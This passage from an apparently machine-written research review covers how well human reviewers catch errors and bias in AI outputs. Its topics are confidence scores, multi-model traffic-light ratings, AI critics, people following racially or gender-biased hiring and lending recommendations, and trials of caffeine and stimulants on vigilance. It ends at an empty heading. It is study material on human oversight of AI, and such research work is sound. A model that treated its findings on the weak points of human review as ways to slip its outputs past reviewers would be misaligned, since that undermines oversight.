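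Online research may still be useful. Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, almost the same as the people who had the model's help, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

Among people who saw GPT-4's answers but not its research questions, the standard deviation of the scores was only four percentage points. If each person had independently had a 74% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about six points. Scores this close to the model's accuracy suggest that most people usually followed its answers. The answers may therefore have prevented some mistakes by weak researchers but also kept strong ones from doing better. This is only a hypothesis, because the comparison group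 had just ten people and they weren't randomly assigned to it.

Larger payments don't seem to have solved the problem. The last 39 participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer, far more than the few pence at stake in the emissions experiment, but they still became more confident in the model's wrong answers after doing research. Among participants without the lists, accuracy was 74% with or without the bonus. The researchers also changed the instructions when they introduced the bonus, and they didn't assign it at random, so this is only weak evidence about incentives.

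Citing sources could make research quicker by showing reviewers where to look. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on incorrect answers when the chatbot provided sources. But a citation can also make an answer look trustworthy to someone who never opens the source, so its value depends on whether reviewers read the source and whether it contains the claim.

### When the reviewer already knows the answer

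Both studies had less encouraging results than an influential earlier experiment. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the model or people alone. They suggested that this was partly because participants questioned the model skilfully, for instance by cross-examining it or asking for particular facts.

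Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, however, and found that on questions from MMLU, the exam for language models, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were significantly *less* likely to answer correctly. The same was true in a repeat of the experiment.

They suggest that many people followed a simpler strategy, answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if no one evaluates the model's arguments. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right, and a person knows the answers to a random 20% of them. If the person answers those and accepts the model's answers to the rest, the pair will be right 76% of the time.

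The advantage shrinks as models improve. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same person would raise the score by only one percentage point, to 96%.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions may have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern even if questioning the model helped. The strategy also doesn't easily explain why people outperformed the model on the experiment's other task, which tested understanding of long texts. Recchia and colleagues conclude only that people's own knowledge probably contributed to the result.

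If they are right, the most useful reviewers are those with knowledge the AI lacks. A lawyer who knows about a recent local ruling can correct a model that has no information about it, whether or not the model shows its reasoning.

### Confidence scores

A reviewer can use confidence scores to decide which answers to check first, although a score gives no evidence about an answer's content. To be useful for setting priorities, the scores have to be *calibrated*, which means that of the answers the AI rates as 80% likely to be right, about 80% are.

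Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested calibrated scores in a fact-checking experiment. In July 2024, 1,501 U.S. adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia articles were true. Each statement appeared beside GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, which the researchers had calibrated using the known answers. Participants could look things up, and earned 35 cents for each correct judgment and a chance to win $20.

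They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with the 73.3% they would have achieved by always following the AI. The results were close only because people did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. The next table shows their estimated accuracy at three levels of the AI's rating.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy from following the AI | People's accuracy |
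|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People helped the most when the AI was unsure. When it was confident, they overruled it too often and would have done better to follow it.

They also spent about 40% less time on statements that the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated as equally likely to be true or false. This may be sensible, even though it resembles automation bias, because people with limited time should spend it where the AI is least reliable.

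The reduced effort seems to have done little harm. Agarwal and colleagues ran a second experiment in which people judged some statements with the AI's probability and others without it. The probability raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, even though people made about 10% less effort. They also estimated how good people's judgement would have been at this lower effort without the AI's probability. The lower effort clearly worsened it only for statements the AI rated as probably false, and by less than three percentage points.

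People's overconfidence in their own judgement was a bigger problem. When they said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people's accuracy would have risen by 1.7 percentage points if they had given their own judgement the right weight, but by only 0.1 points if they had given the AI's rating the right weight. By contrast, the radiologists in the earlier research judged their own abilities fairly well but gave the AI too little weight. Different reviewers may therefore need different instructions for using a confidence score.

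The score doesn't have to be precise. People were just as accurate when they saw only one of three values (24%, 57% or 81%) as when they saw the AI's exact probability. Three colours might work equally well, but the experiment tested only numbers.

Confidence scores were more useful for deciding which statements people should judge than for helping them judge those statements. When the AI judged the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest, overall accuracy was 74.9% if people saw the AI's probabilities for their statements and 74.7% if they didn't.

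Agarwal and colleagues also made estimates for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right on 86.4% of statements by itself with web access. They predicted that accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people made every decision after seeing the model's confidence scores, but would be 86.7% if people decided only the 14% of statements on which the model was least certain.

These predictions assume that people would treat the new model's scores as they treated GPT-4o's in 2024. Errors in the answer key also matter more as models improve. The researchers checked 20 of the new model's apparent mistakes and found that 12 were due to an incorrect or ambiguous label.

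If employers stopped reviewing the answers an AI is confident in, they would miss any mistakes in those answers. The fact-checking experiment counted every mistake equally, but a confident error about a drug dose could be much more harmful than several uncertain ones about spelling. A confidence score calibrated on Wikipedia statements may also be badly wrong on contracts. Employers would need to test the AI's scores on questions from their own work with known answers, and keep checking a sample of the answers it is confident in.

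### A traffic light from other models

Designers can ask other models to rate an answer instead of relying on the original model's confidence in it. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had taken AI training. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

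The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, meant to give physicians realistic expectations. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored their diagnostic reasoning. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial of AI-trained physicians, flawed advice on three of six cases lowered scores by 14 points, so a gain of this size might offset about half of that loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different physicians and recommendations.

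The benefit probably came from the traffic light, because the benchmark score was the same for every case and so couldn't help physicians decide which recommendations to doubt. But the physicians received both cues together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

It is also unclear whether the physicians caught more of ChatGPT's errors. According to the trial's registry entry, the main question was whether the cues would make physicians less likely to accept incorrect recommendations, but the abstract reports one average score for all six cases. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, physicians scored about 15 points higher on those. But some of it could have come from the other three, if a green light reassured physicians who would otherwise have rejected good advice. That would be useful too, but it wouldn't mean that physicians detected more errors.

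Separate scores for right and wrong advice would answer that question, but they wouldn't show whether the physicians had examined the evidence more carefully or just followed a second machine. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, and green for the rest. A physician who rejected every red recommendation and accepted every green one would have a d′ of about 2.1 without reading any of the cases.

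To tell these apart, researchers could include cases in which the light is wrong. If a correct recommendation gets a red light, physicians who respond by looking again should often notice that it is correct, while those who just obey the light would reject it. Testing a green light on a wrong recommendation would be even more important, because it might make physicians less careful than they would be without a light.

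If the light is more accurate than the physician, patients may be better off when the physician follows it. But an employer could then use the red lights to decide which cases need a second opinion, and shouldn't count the physician and the light as two independent safeguards.

Planted errors may also make the light look more reliable than it would be in practice. Other models may easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted into an otherwise sound recommendation. They may miss more of ChatGPT's own errors, because models trained on similar data can share misconceptions. If all three rated such an answer highly, the physician would see a green light for a wrong answer.

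### AI-written critiques

A critique gives reviewers more information than a traffic light because it describes what might be wrong. For example, a reviewer could check whether the second paragraph of a 500-word report confuses revenue with profit, rather than just doubting the whole report. This could make checking easier and help reviewers who lack the knowledge to find the error themselves.

Saunders and colleagues proposed in 2022 that models could criticise answers to help people evaluate them. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist, so they could filter out some of its mistakes.

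The research questions in the second study by Recchia and colleagues were a mild form of critique, since they pointed to claims that might be wrong without labelling them as errors. They didn't help, which shows that a list of things to check isn't helpful in itself. GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the questions, so it may have been least likely to write questions about the claims it had got wrong. A critic from a different model family might do better, as might one with access to sources that the first model didn't have.

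False critiques become a bigger problem as errors become rarer. A critic might find fault with 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If half of the answers are wrong, as in many experiments, four out of five of its critiques are about wrong answers. If only 5% are wrong, the proportion falls to about one in six. Reviewers might then learn to ignore the critic, or believe it and reject many right answers.

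Whether this matters depends on how easily reviewers can dismiss a false critique. If the critic says a total is wrong and gives a different one, anyone can check the sum in seconds. But a reviewer who doesn't know the law can't tell whether the answer or the critic is right when the critic says a contract clause is unenforceable. A fair test would therefore pair both right and wrong answers with both sound and mistaken critiques, and include reviewers who can't judge the subject themselves.

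## What helps reviewers notice social bias in AI outputs?

Social bias means treating people worse because of their race, gender, nationality or other group membership. It often involves no specific error, such as a wrong total or a misread clause, that a critique could point to. Sometimes it is visible in one output, as when a chatbot repeats a stereotype. But when an AI system ranks applicants or borrowers, each recommendation may look reasonable, and the unfairness appears only across many of them.

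In two large experiments on hiring and lending, people's choices shifted towards the groups that a biased AI favoured. A bias-awareness exercise made choices less stereotypical but did not clearly weaken the AI's influence. Professionals who knew that a system could lead them to discriminate followed it as readily as others followed a fair one.

### Why single cases hide bias

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for similar jobs and are equally well qualified. An AI system recommends 60 of the men and 40 of the women for interview. A reviewer who opens one rejected woman's file might read that she has little experience managing budgets. That may be true and a sensible reason to reject her, but it may be just as true of several men the AI recommended.

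Reading a few more files doesn't help much. If a reviewer reads the files of ten men and ten women, there is about a 24% chance that the AI recommended at least as many women as men. Across all 200 files, the chance of such a misleading result is well under 1%, but someone has to count the recommendations to see the difference.

This also makes it hard to calculate a hit rate. If the AI had treated the women like the men, 20 more of them would have got an interview, but there is no way to tell which 20. An experimenter could instead show people batches of decisions from fair and biased systems, then count how often they call each kind of system biased. That would give a hit rate, a false alarm rate and a d′. The two experiments below measured whom people chose, not what they noticed.

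### Hiring with a biased AI

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how far people follow racially biased hiring recommendations. The analysis covered 528 online participants in the United States. In each round, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was clearly unqualified, which helped to disguise the purpose of the study and showed who was not paying attention. All the candidates were men, and their names and club memberships signalled their race.

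Participants had to choose three people, so those who avoided the unqualified candidate always favoured one race by two to one. Participants did the first round without AI. In the other three rounds, a simulated AI marked each candidate with a green tick or a red cross. Its recommendations were balanced in one round, moderately biased in one and severely biased in one. The table gives estimates for high-status jobs, such as sales engineer.

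| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People showed no significant racial preference of their own, but they mostly followed the AI's. For low-status jobs, they sided with a severely biased AI about 85% of the time.

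The University of Washington press release *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) takes the 90% figure to mean that even if people can recognise AI bias, their awareness is too weak to cancel it out. The experiment can't show this, because nobody asked participants whether they had noticed any bias. They also had little chance to notice it, since each person saw only one severely biased round, in which the AI recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. A fair system that picked two of the four candidates at random would also choose two of the same race one time in three.

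Participants also had no strong reason to disagree with the AI, since the four candidates were about equally good. But the experiment does show how easily reviewers can let bias through when they see cases one at a time and find nothing wrong with any of them.

### A bias-awareness exercise

Wilson and colleagues also tested an *implicit association test*, which some employers use in training on unconscious bias. People sort words and pictures as fast as they can by pressing keys, and the test compares their speed when different categories share a key. If someone is quicker when White faces share a key with words like "competent" than when Black faces do, they are said to associate White people with high status. The test took about five minutes.

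The researchers randomly assigned participants to take the test either before or after choosing candidates. People who chose candidates first favoured White candidates more for high-status jobs than for low-status ones. Taking the test first reduced or reversed this difference (p = .006).

For high-status jobs, the share of people favouring Black or Hispanic candidates rose by about 13 percentage points. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the change came mainly from low-status jobs, where people became about 13 points less likely to favour the Asian candidates. This made their choices less stereotypical but didn't help Asian applicants for those jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of these individual differences was. The press release oversimplifies the result by describing it as a 13% drop in bias.

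More importantly for reviewers, the exercise did not clearly make people less likely to follow the AI. The change in the AI's influence was not significant across all jobs (p = .058) or when the analysis allowed for job status (p = .62). The first result is close enough to the usual threshold that a larger trial might find an effect. So far, there is evidence that the exercise changed whom people chose, but no measure of whether it helped them detect bias.

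It's also unclear why their choices changed. The researchers told participants the study was about efficiency, but sorting faces by race alongside words about competence may have revealed the real topic. People may then have chosen more carefully because they thought someone was checking for racism. Their test scores did not predict their choices, so the test probably didn't work by showing each person how biased they were. Wilson and colleagues suggest that other reminders about stereotypes might work as well.

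### Familiar and unfamiliar bias

People may notice some biases more easily because they have heard of them. After the task, about 15% of participants said the AI's recommendations had not been important to their decisions. When the AI's severe bias matched common stereotypes, favouring White candidates for high-status jobs and non-White candidates for low-status ones, this group's choices differed by only four percentage points on average from choices made without AI. When the bias was reversed, the difference was 49 points.

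So people who thought the AI had not mattered were hardly affected by the familiar bias but strongly affected by the unfamiliar one. But each participant saw bias in only one direction, so the two figures come from different people. The analysis was also exploratory, the group was small, and participants gave their opinions after making their choices. If the pattern is real, a course that covers only well-known stereotypes would leave reviewers exposed to biases they don't expect.

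Two earlier experiments also suggest that noticing bias matters. Wilson and colleagues cite Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), who used German and Turkish job candidates and found that people relied less on the AI's recommendations when they noticed the bias. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites Jussupow and colleagues (2021), who found that only evaluators aware of gender stereotypes relied less on a gender-biased system. People who notice bias may be more sceptical or more careful in other ways, so neither result shows that teaching people to notice it would have the same effect.

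### Professionals who knew the AI could discriminate

The Joint Research Centre's own experiment comes closer to testing disclosure. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

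The applicants were real people who had already done a task. Those in the hiring version had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and those in the lending version had received money and decided how much to pay back. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

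One group of professionals had no AI. A second had a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The third had a "generic" AI, which used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and told the second group that their AI had been designed to avoid this. Both groups saw a table of the AI's preferences, and every recommendation came with an explanation that graded each characteristic. One explanation from the discriminatory system showed the bias plainly, with two plus signs for "Male" and two minus signs for "Female".

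The professionals were no less likely to follow the discriminatory AI than the fair one. They tended to favour women without AI, neither gender with the fair AI, and men with the discriminatory AI. The discriminatory AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce their bias by nationality.

The warning and explanation may have helped somewhat, since no group used the discriminatory AI without them, and such a group might have followed it even more. But knowing about the problem was not enough to solve it, as with the Greek teachers who distrusted AI but kept its harsh grades.

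The professionals did not follow either AI closely. When the AI's grades favoured one applicant by two points, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the professionals as showing algorithm aversion, not automation bias. But a weak influence on each decision can still produce a large gap between groups. If an AI favoured the man in every pair and people otherwise had no preference, at that rate they would choose 55 men for every 45 women.

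### When discrimination pays

Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. The discriminatory system was also more accurate than the fair one in the researchers' checks (about 91% against 85%), although they had no separate data to confirm this. Overriding a discriminatory recommendation could therefore look like a mistake to someone paid by results.

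This makes social bias different from errors in a maths answer or a diagnosis. Bonuses and accountability might make reviewers check those answers more carefully, but they could make discrimination worse if they reward only accuracy. An employer who wants reviewers to resist bias has to reward fairness separately, or at least tell them that fairness comes first.

Gaudeul and colleagues' follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals support this. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, but the experiment did not test whether such guidance would change anyone's decisions. The 13 volunteers also may not represent the other 1,398.

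### Reviewers' own prejudices

A reviewer who shares the AI's bias will see nothing wrong with its recommendations. If they believe men make better managers, a shortlist of only men will look reasonable to them. Teaching this person how AI systems fail might not help, and making them pause before accepting might only give them more time to find reasons to agree.

Before making their choices, the professionals in the European experiment said which kinds of applicant they preferred. Germans and Italians both tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These preferences predicted their choices equally strongly whether they had no AI, a fair AI or a discriminatory one.

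Gaudeul and colleagues go further and conclude that people overrode the fair AI to favour applicants they preferred, and followed the discriminatory AI more when its advice matched their preferences. But a person who prefers men will agree more often with an AI that favours men, even without looking at its advice. Since preferences had the same effect in all three groups, the data fit a simpler explanation, in which people's preferences and the AI's advice influenced their choices independently.

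In the American experiment, by contrast, neither scores on the association test nor answers to a questionnaire about race and status clearly predicted choices. This may be because the questionnaire asked how society views each group, whereas the European researchers asked people directly whom they would favour. A person with no prejudice could truthfully report that society sees White people as more competent.

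Neither experiment tested whether prejudiced reviewers benefit less from training. The European results do suggest that better information about the AI can help only to a limited extent, because even a reviewer who resists all of the AI's bias still has their own.

### Counting decisions by group

Group-level monitoring avoids this problem because it does not require anyone to judge individual cases correctly. An employer counts how many applicants from each group the AI recommended and how many the reviewers accepted. A prejudiced reviewer's decisions show up in the acceptance counts even if the reviewer is unaware of the prejudice.

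Counting at both stages also shows where a gap comes from. If an AI recommends 50% of men and 50% of women, all equally qualified, but reviewers accept 55% of the men and 45% of the women, the reviewers introduced the gap, and testing the AI alone would miss it. The Joint Research Centre's report therefore recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and reviewing the cases in which people override the AI.

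The report also suggests giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. A display beside each case might show that the AI has recommended 60% of men and 40% of women so far. Gaudeul and colleagues did not test such a display, but it would reveal a pattern that reviewers can't see in individual files. It wouldn't show which women the AI had wrongly rejected. Reviewers might respond by accepting more women at random, which would change the criterion for one group without improving sensitivity. The display would be more useful if it led reviewers to reread the borderline rejections.

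Monitoring acceptance rates for bias requires many decisions. An employer needs just under 100 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 60% and 40% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 390 from each group if the rates are 55% and 45%. Different acceptance rates also don't prove bias if the groups differ in relevant qualifications, and equal rates can hide bias against a better-qualified group.

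An auditor may not have the data or the authority to do the counting. At WIDE+'s *Online Roundtable Increasing Transparency to reduce Discrimination in AI assisted Hiring* (2025), Galdón-Clavell explained that the interaction between people and AI complicates auditing, especially when recruiters use another company's system and can see little of how it operates. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) point out in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* that few laws require audits of hiring systems. New York City requires companies to disclose how their systems perform, but there are exemptions where humans are still involved, according to GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates in new test*. Such exemptions make sense only if the humans correct the bias, and they did not in either experiment.

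Employers with few applicants can create more test cases by changing the names on résumés. Wilson and colleagues used this approach to set a realistic level of bias for their experiment, producing 16,384 résumés from 64 work histories by varying names and club memberships. Three language models then ranked the résumés for 16 occupations. In the comparison between White and Black candidates, the top 10% contained significantly more White candidates in 44 of 48 tests and significantly more Black candidates in three. Since both groups had the same work histories, differences in experience can't explain the gap. A test like this can reveal bias before the AI processes real applicants, but it doesn't measure what reviewers will do with the recommendations.

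## Do caffeine and prescription stimulants improve error detection?

No published trial appears to have tested whether stimulants help reviewers catch errors in AI outputs. The evidence comes from other tasks, such as proofreading, reacting to signals on a screen and solving puzzles.

In these trials, caffeine and modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, kept tired people more attentive. The benefits for rested people were small and uncertain. Caffeine helped people find grammatical mistakes in a news story but not spelling mistakes. Prescription stimulants made people work longer on a hard puzzle but did not improve their solutions.

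### What the drugs could change

Caffeine blocks the brain's receptors for adenosine, a substance that builds up during waking hours and makes people sleepy. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) slows the removal of dopamine and noradrenaline, two chemical messengers that affect motivation and alertness. Amphetamine does the same and also makes brain cells release more dopamine. Modafinil also slows the removal of dopamine and affects several other messengers, but researchers don't fully understand how it keeps people awake.

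These drugs could help reviewers whose attention fades or who don't put in enough effort. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”* cites research by Volkow and colleagues in which methylphenidate made students rate monotonous tasks, such as maths exercises, as more interesting. That might help someone who checks hundreds of similar outputs a day.

A stimulant can't supply missing knowledge. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors when paying attention, but drifts off and accepts 10% of outputs without really reading them. They would catch 54% of errors overall, and a drug that prevented every lapse would raise this to 60%. A reviewer who drifts off equally often, but doesn't know the subject and catches only 10% of errors when alert, would go from 9% to 10%.

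There is also no obvious reason why a stimulant would make people defer less to a machine. The Greek teachers who corrected only about half of the error in a harsh grade had just one exercise to mark, so fading attention is unlikely to explain why they didn't correct the rest.

### Proofreading after caffeine

Proofreading resembles AI review more than most laboratory tasks do, because people look for mistakes in a text that someone else wrote. Tufts Now's *Coffee and the Mind* (2012) describes two experiments by Brunyé, Taylor and colleagues. In the first, 36 people who normally drank about half a cup of coffee a day took a capsule in each of several sessions, without knowing the dose. The capsules contained 0, 100, 200 or 400 mg of caffeine (eight ounces of coffee contain about 100 mg). Forty-five minutes after each capsule, participants had five minutes to find and correct the mistakes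 in a one-page news story. The second experiment repeated this with people who drank about three cups a day.

| Type of mistake | Light coffee drinkers | Heavier coffee drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled short word | No effect | No effect |
| Misspelled long word | No effect | No effect |
| Wrong word that sounds the same | No effect | No effect |
| Wrong verb tense or agreement | Better, levelling off at 200 mg | Better, with a peak at 400 mg |

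Participants improved on only one of four types of mistake, but it was the same type in both experiments, which makes a fluke less likely. If caffeine had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of a significant result for the same type in both would be about 1%.

These are hit rates, so they don't directly show whether people also "corrected" more words that were already right. But people repaired more of the grammatical mistakes as well as detecting more, which they would not have done just by marking words more freely.

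Brunyé and colleagues suggest that caffeine helps people combine information from across a text. Readers need to do this to notice a wrong verb, because they have to remember its subject or the tense of the surrounding sentences, whereas a misspelled word looks wrong by itself. *Caffeine improves text reading and global perception* makes a similar claim based on two studies with 24 and 53 participants. Support from a map task is weak. In *Caffeine Promotes Global Spatial Processing in Habitual and Non-Habitual Caffeine Consumers*, regular consumers were slightly more accurate about distant places on a map after 400 mg of caffeine, but the difference was not statistically significant (standardised effect 0.35, p < .07).

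If the explanation is right, caffeine might help a reviewer notice that the fourth paragraph of an AI-written report contradicts the first. It would help less with an invented reference or a wrong date, which can appear in a consistent text. The only errors that caffeine helped people find were grammatical, and language models make few of those.

An older trial, *Effects of caffeine on mood and memory (1988)*, also found a benefit only on certain tasks. Its 95 young adults took 0, 200 or 400 mg of caffeine, which made no significant difference to most measures of thinking, learning and memory. The exception was cancellation tasks, where 200 mg helped more with the versions that involved addition and multiplication than with a simpler one that used only digits.

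### Noticing one's own slips

Methylphenidate may help people realise they have just made a mistake. *Neurochemical Enhancement of Conscious Error Awareness* (Hester, Nandam and colleagues, 2012) tested this in a crossover trial with 27 healthy men. Over four weekly sessions, each man took 30 mg of methylphenidate, 60 mg of atomoxetine (another drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, or ADHD), 30 mg of the antidepressant citalopram and a placebo, one per session in random order.

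Ninety minutes later, they lay in a brain scanner and watched 1,350 colour words, each on screen for 0.8 seconds. They had to press a button for every word unless it repeated the previous one or matched the colour of its own lettering, such as "red" in red letters. If they realised they had pressed when they shouldn't have, they pressed a different button on the next word.

The men noticed a significantly larger share of their errors after methylphenidate than after the placebo or either of the other drugs. The published effect size, a Cohen's d of 2.34, would be extraordinarily large for a single dose. It is also hard to reconcile with the trial's overall test of differences between the drugs (F = 10.28), which on the usual assumptions implies a d of at most about 1.5. The benefit is probably real but smaller than the published figure.

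The outcome was again a hit rate, so the men may only have become readier to press the second button.

Noticing one's own slip also requires much less than finding a mistake in someone else's work. The men knew both rules, and the error was a button press they had made about a second earlier. A reviewer has to compare the AI's answer with other evidence. Hester and colleagues therefore show that a stimulant can affect how people monitor their own actions, which is quite different from judging a diagnosis or a contract summary.

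Caffeine may affect the same kind of monitoring. *The Caffeinated Brain Part 1* describes a study in which doses of 3 and 5 mg per kilogram of body weight strengthened two brain signals that follow a person's own mistakes. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for changes in the number of mistakes. But a stronger signal doesn't necessarily mean that people notice more errors. *Error awareness and the insula* concludes that dopamine and noradrenaline are probably important for noticing errors, but notes that very few studies have examined this.

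### Keeping tired people alert

The clearest benefits are in people who are awake when they would normally be asleep. *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers* (Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues, 2022) studied 32 volunteers from the Dutch air force, 21 of them pilots. They took 200 mg of modafinil on one night, 300 mg of caffeine on another and a placebo on a third, though two volunteers missed the caffeine night. They took each dose just after midnight, when they had been awake for about 17 hours.

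They took two ten-minute tests six times between 1 and 8 a.m. One measured how fast they reacted to a red signal, and a reaction that took half a second or longer counted as a lapse. In the other, they used a joystick to keep a moving dot in place while watching a shape that alternated between a square and a diamond every second. Now and then a hexagon appeared, and they had to press a key. The number of missed hexagons is the measure most similar to missing rare errors. The table shows when each drug produced significantly better results than the placebo.

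| | Caffeine | Modafinil |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer lapses | 2 to 8 hours after the dose | 2 to 8 hours |
| Faster reactions to hexagons | 4 to 8 hours | 4 to 8 hours |
| Fewer missed hexagons | 6 and 8 hours | 6 and 8 hours |
| Less sleepiness | 4 and 6 hours | 4 to 8 hours |

Modafinil's effects lasted longer. Eight hours after the dose, people had fewer lapses and felt less sleepy with modafinil than with caffeine. Testing ended then, so the trial can't show when either drug's effects wore off.

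Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues don't give standardised effect sizes, but their test statistics allow a rough calculation. Treatment accounted for about 34% of the variation in the number of lapses between a person's nights, but only about 12% of the variation in the share of hexagons missed. The evidence for an effect on missed hexagons is also weaker (p = .045 for the overall difference between treatments). The test has no published false alarm rate, so d′ can't be calculated.

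Expectations may explain part of the benefit, because someone who knows they have taken a stimulant may try harder on a boring test. The volunteers guessed their treatment correctly 57% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among three options. Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the volunteers remained blind to the treatment.

In another experiment, modafinil seems to have prevented most of the decline in vigilance from a night without sleep. *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* (Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2025) describes a crossover trial in which 11 Belgian student pilots stayed awake for 24 hours, once with two 200 mg doses of modafinil and once with a placebo. At 4 a.m., they averaged 12 lapses on a ten-minute reaction test with the placebo and three with modafinil,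 compared with two or three the previous morning.

Modafinil improved some students' reaction times much more than others'. About 90% of this variation came from consistent differences between people. But this consistency was within a single pair of sessions, so it doesn't show that the same students would benefit the most on another night.

### Small effects in rested people

Preventing a decline is different from making an alert person perform better than usual. People probably review most AI outputs during working hours, after sleeping the night before, so trials on rested people are more relevant.

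Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, tested 48 healthy young men in the early afternoon and asked them to arrive well rested. They randomly assigned 16 men each to 200 mg of caffeine, 20 mg of methylphenidate or 200 mg of modafinil. Each man took his drug in one session and a placebo in another. The table gives the placebo average, then the drug average.

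| | Caffeine | Methylphenidate | Modafinil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time on the attention test (ms) | 403 → 390 | 412 → 391 | 387 → 375 |
| Words recalled after 24 hours (of 72) | 17.6 → 22.8 | 14.1 → 20.7 | 18.6 → 21.1 |
| d′ for telling words heard earlier from new ones | 1.88 → 2.24 | 1.97 → 2.38 | 2.17 → 2.25 |

After correction for the 45 tests in the trial, the only significant differences on the mental tasks were faster reactions with caffeine and better recall with methylphenidate. None of the drugs significantly affected logical reasoning, working memory or speed of processing.

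With 16 men per drug, the trial could easily have missed real effects, as Repantis and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't show that only caffeine, of the three drugs, improves attention. Methylphenidate sped up reactions by 21 ms on average, more than caffeine's 13 ms, but the results varied too much between people for the difference to be significant.

But the effects are small. Modafinil shortened reaction times by 12 ms in these rested men, compared with about 50 ms in the student pilots at 4 a.m., although the two trials used different participants and schedules. Reacting 12 ms faster does not directly help someone who spends two minutes reading an AI-written summary.

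The better recall after methylphenidate also has limited relevance. Remembering a company's sales figure might help a reviewer notice that a later page gives a different one, but the reviewer can usually look back at the text. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites an earlier meta-analysis by Repantis and colleagues in which methylphenidate had some effect on memory but did not significantly improve attention.

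Caffeine's effect also seems to depend on the time of day. *The Neurophysiology of Caffeine as a Central Nervous System Stimulant* describes an experiment by Sherman and colleagues on students who were not morning people. Caffeine improved their performance on tests of deliberate recall between 6 and 8 a.m., but not between 2 and 4 p.m.

Regular coffee drinkers who have to give up caffeine before a trial may be in withdrawal when they take the placebo, so caffeine might only return them to normal. *Cognitive and mood improvements of caffeine in habitual consumers and habitual non-consumers (2005)* points out that most caffeine trials have this problem. Withdrawal could explain the results of the heavier coffee drinkers in the proofreading experiments, but it is less likely to explain the results of those who drank only half a cup a day. The Dutch volunteers stopped consuming caffeine at 5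 p.m., so some may also have been in withdrawal by the following morning.

Withdrawal matters less to employers than to scientists, because staff who drink coffee every day will probably keep doing so. But it means that giving extra caffeine to people who have already had their usual amount may help much less than the trials suggest.

Caffeine might still help rested people with monotonous work. In *Examining the effects of caffeine during an auditory attention task* (Kruger, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people given caffeine reported less spontaneous mind wandering and responded more steadily than people given a placebo. In the visual search experiment by Dewis and colleagues, mind wandering seemed to account for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. Together, these findings suggest caffeine could reduce this low-prevalence effect. However, no experiment has shown that caffeine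 reduces the effect by reducing mind wandering, and both studies relied on self-reported mind wandering.

### More effort on a hard problem

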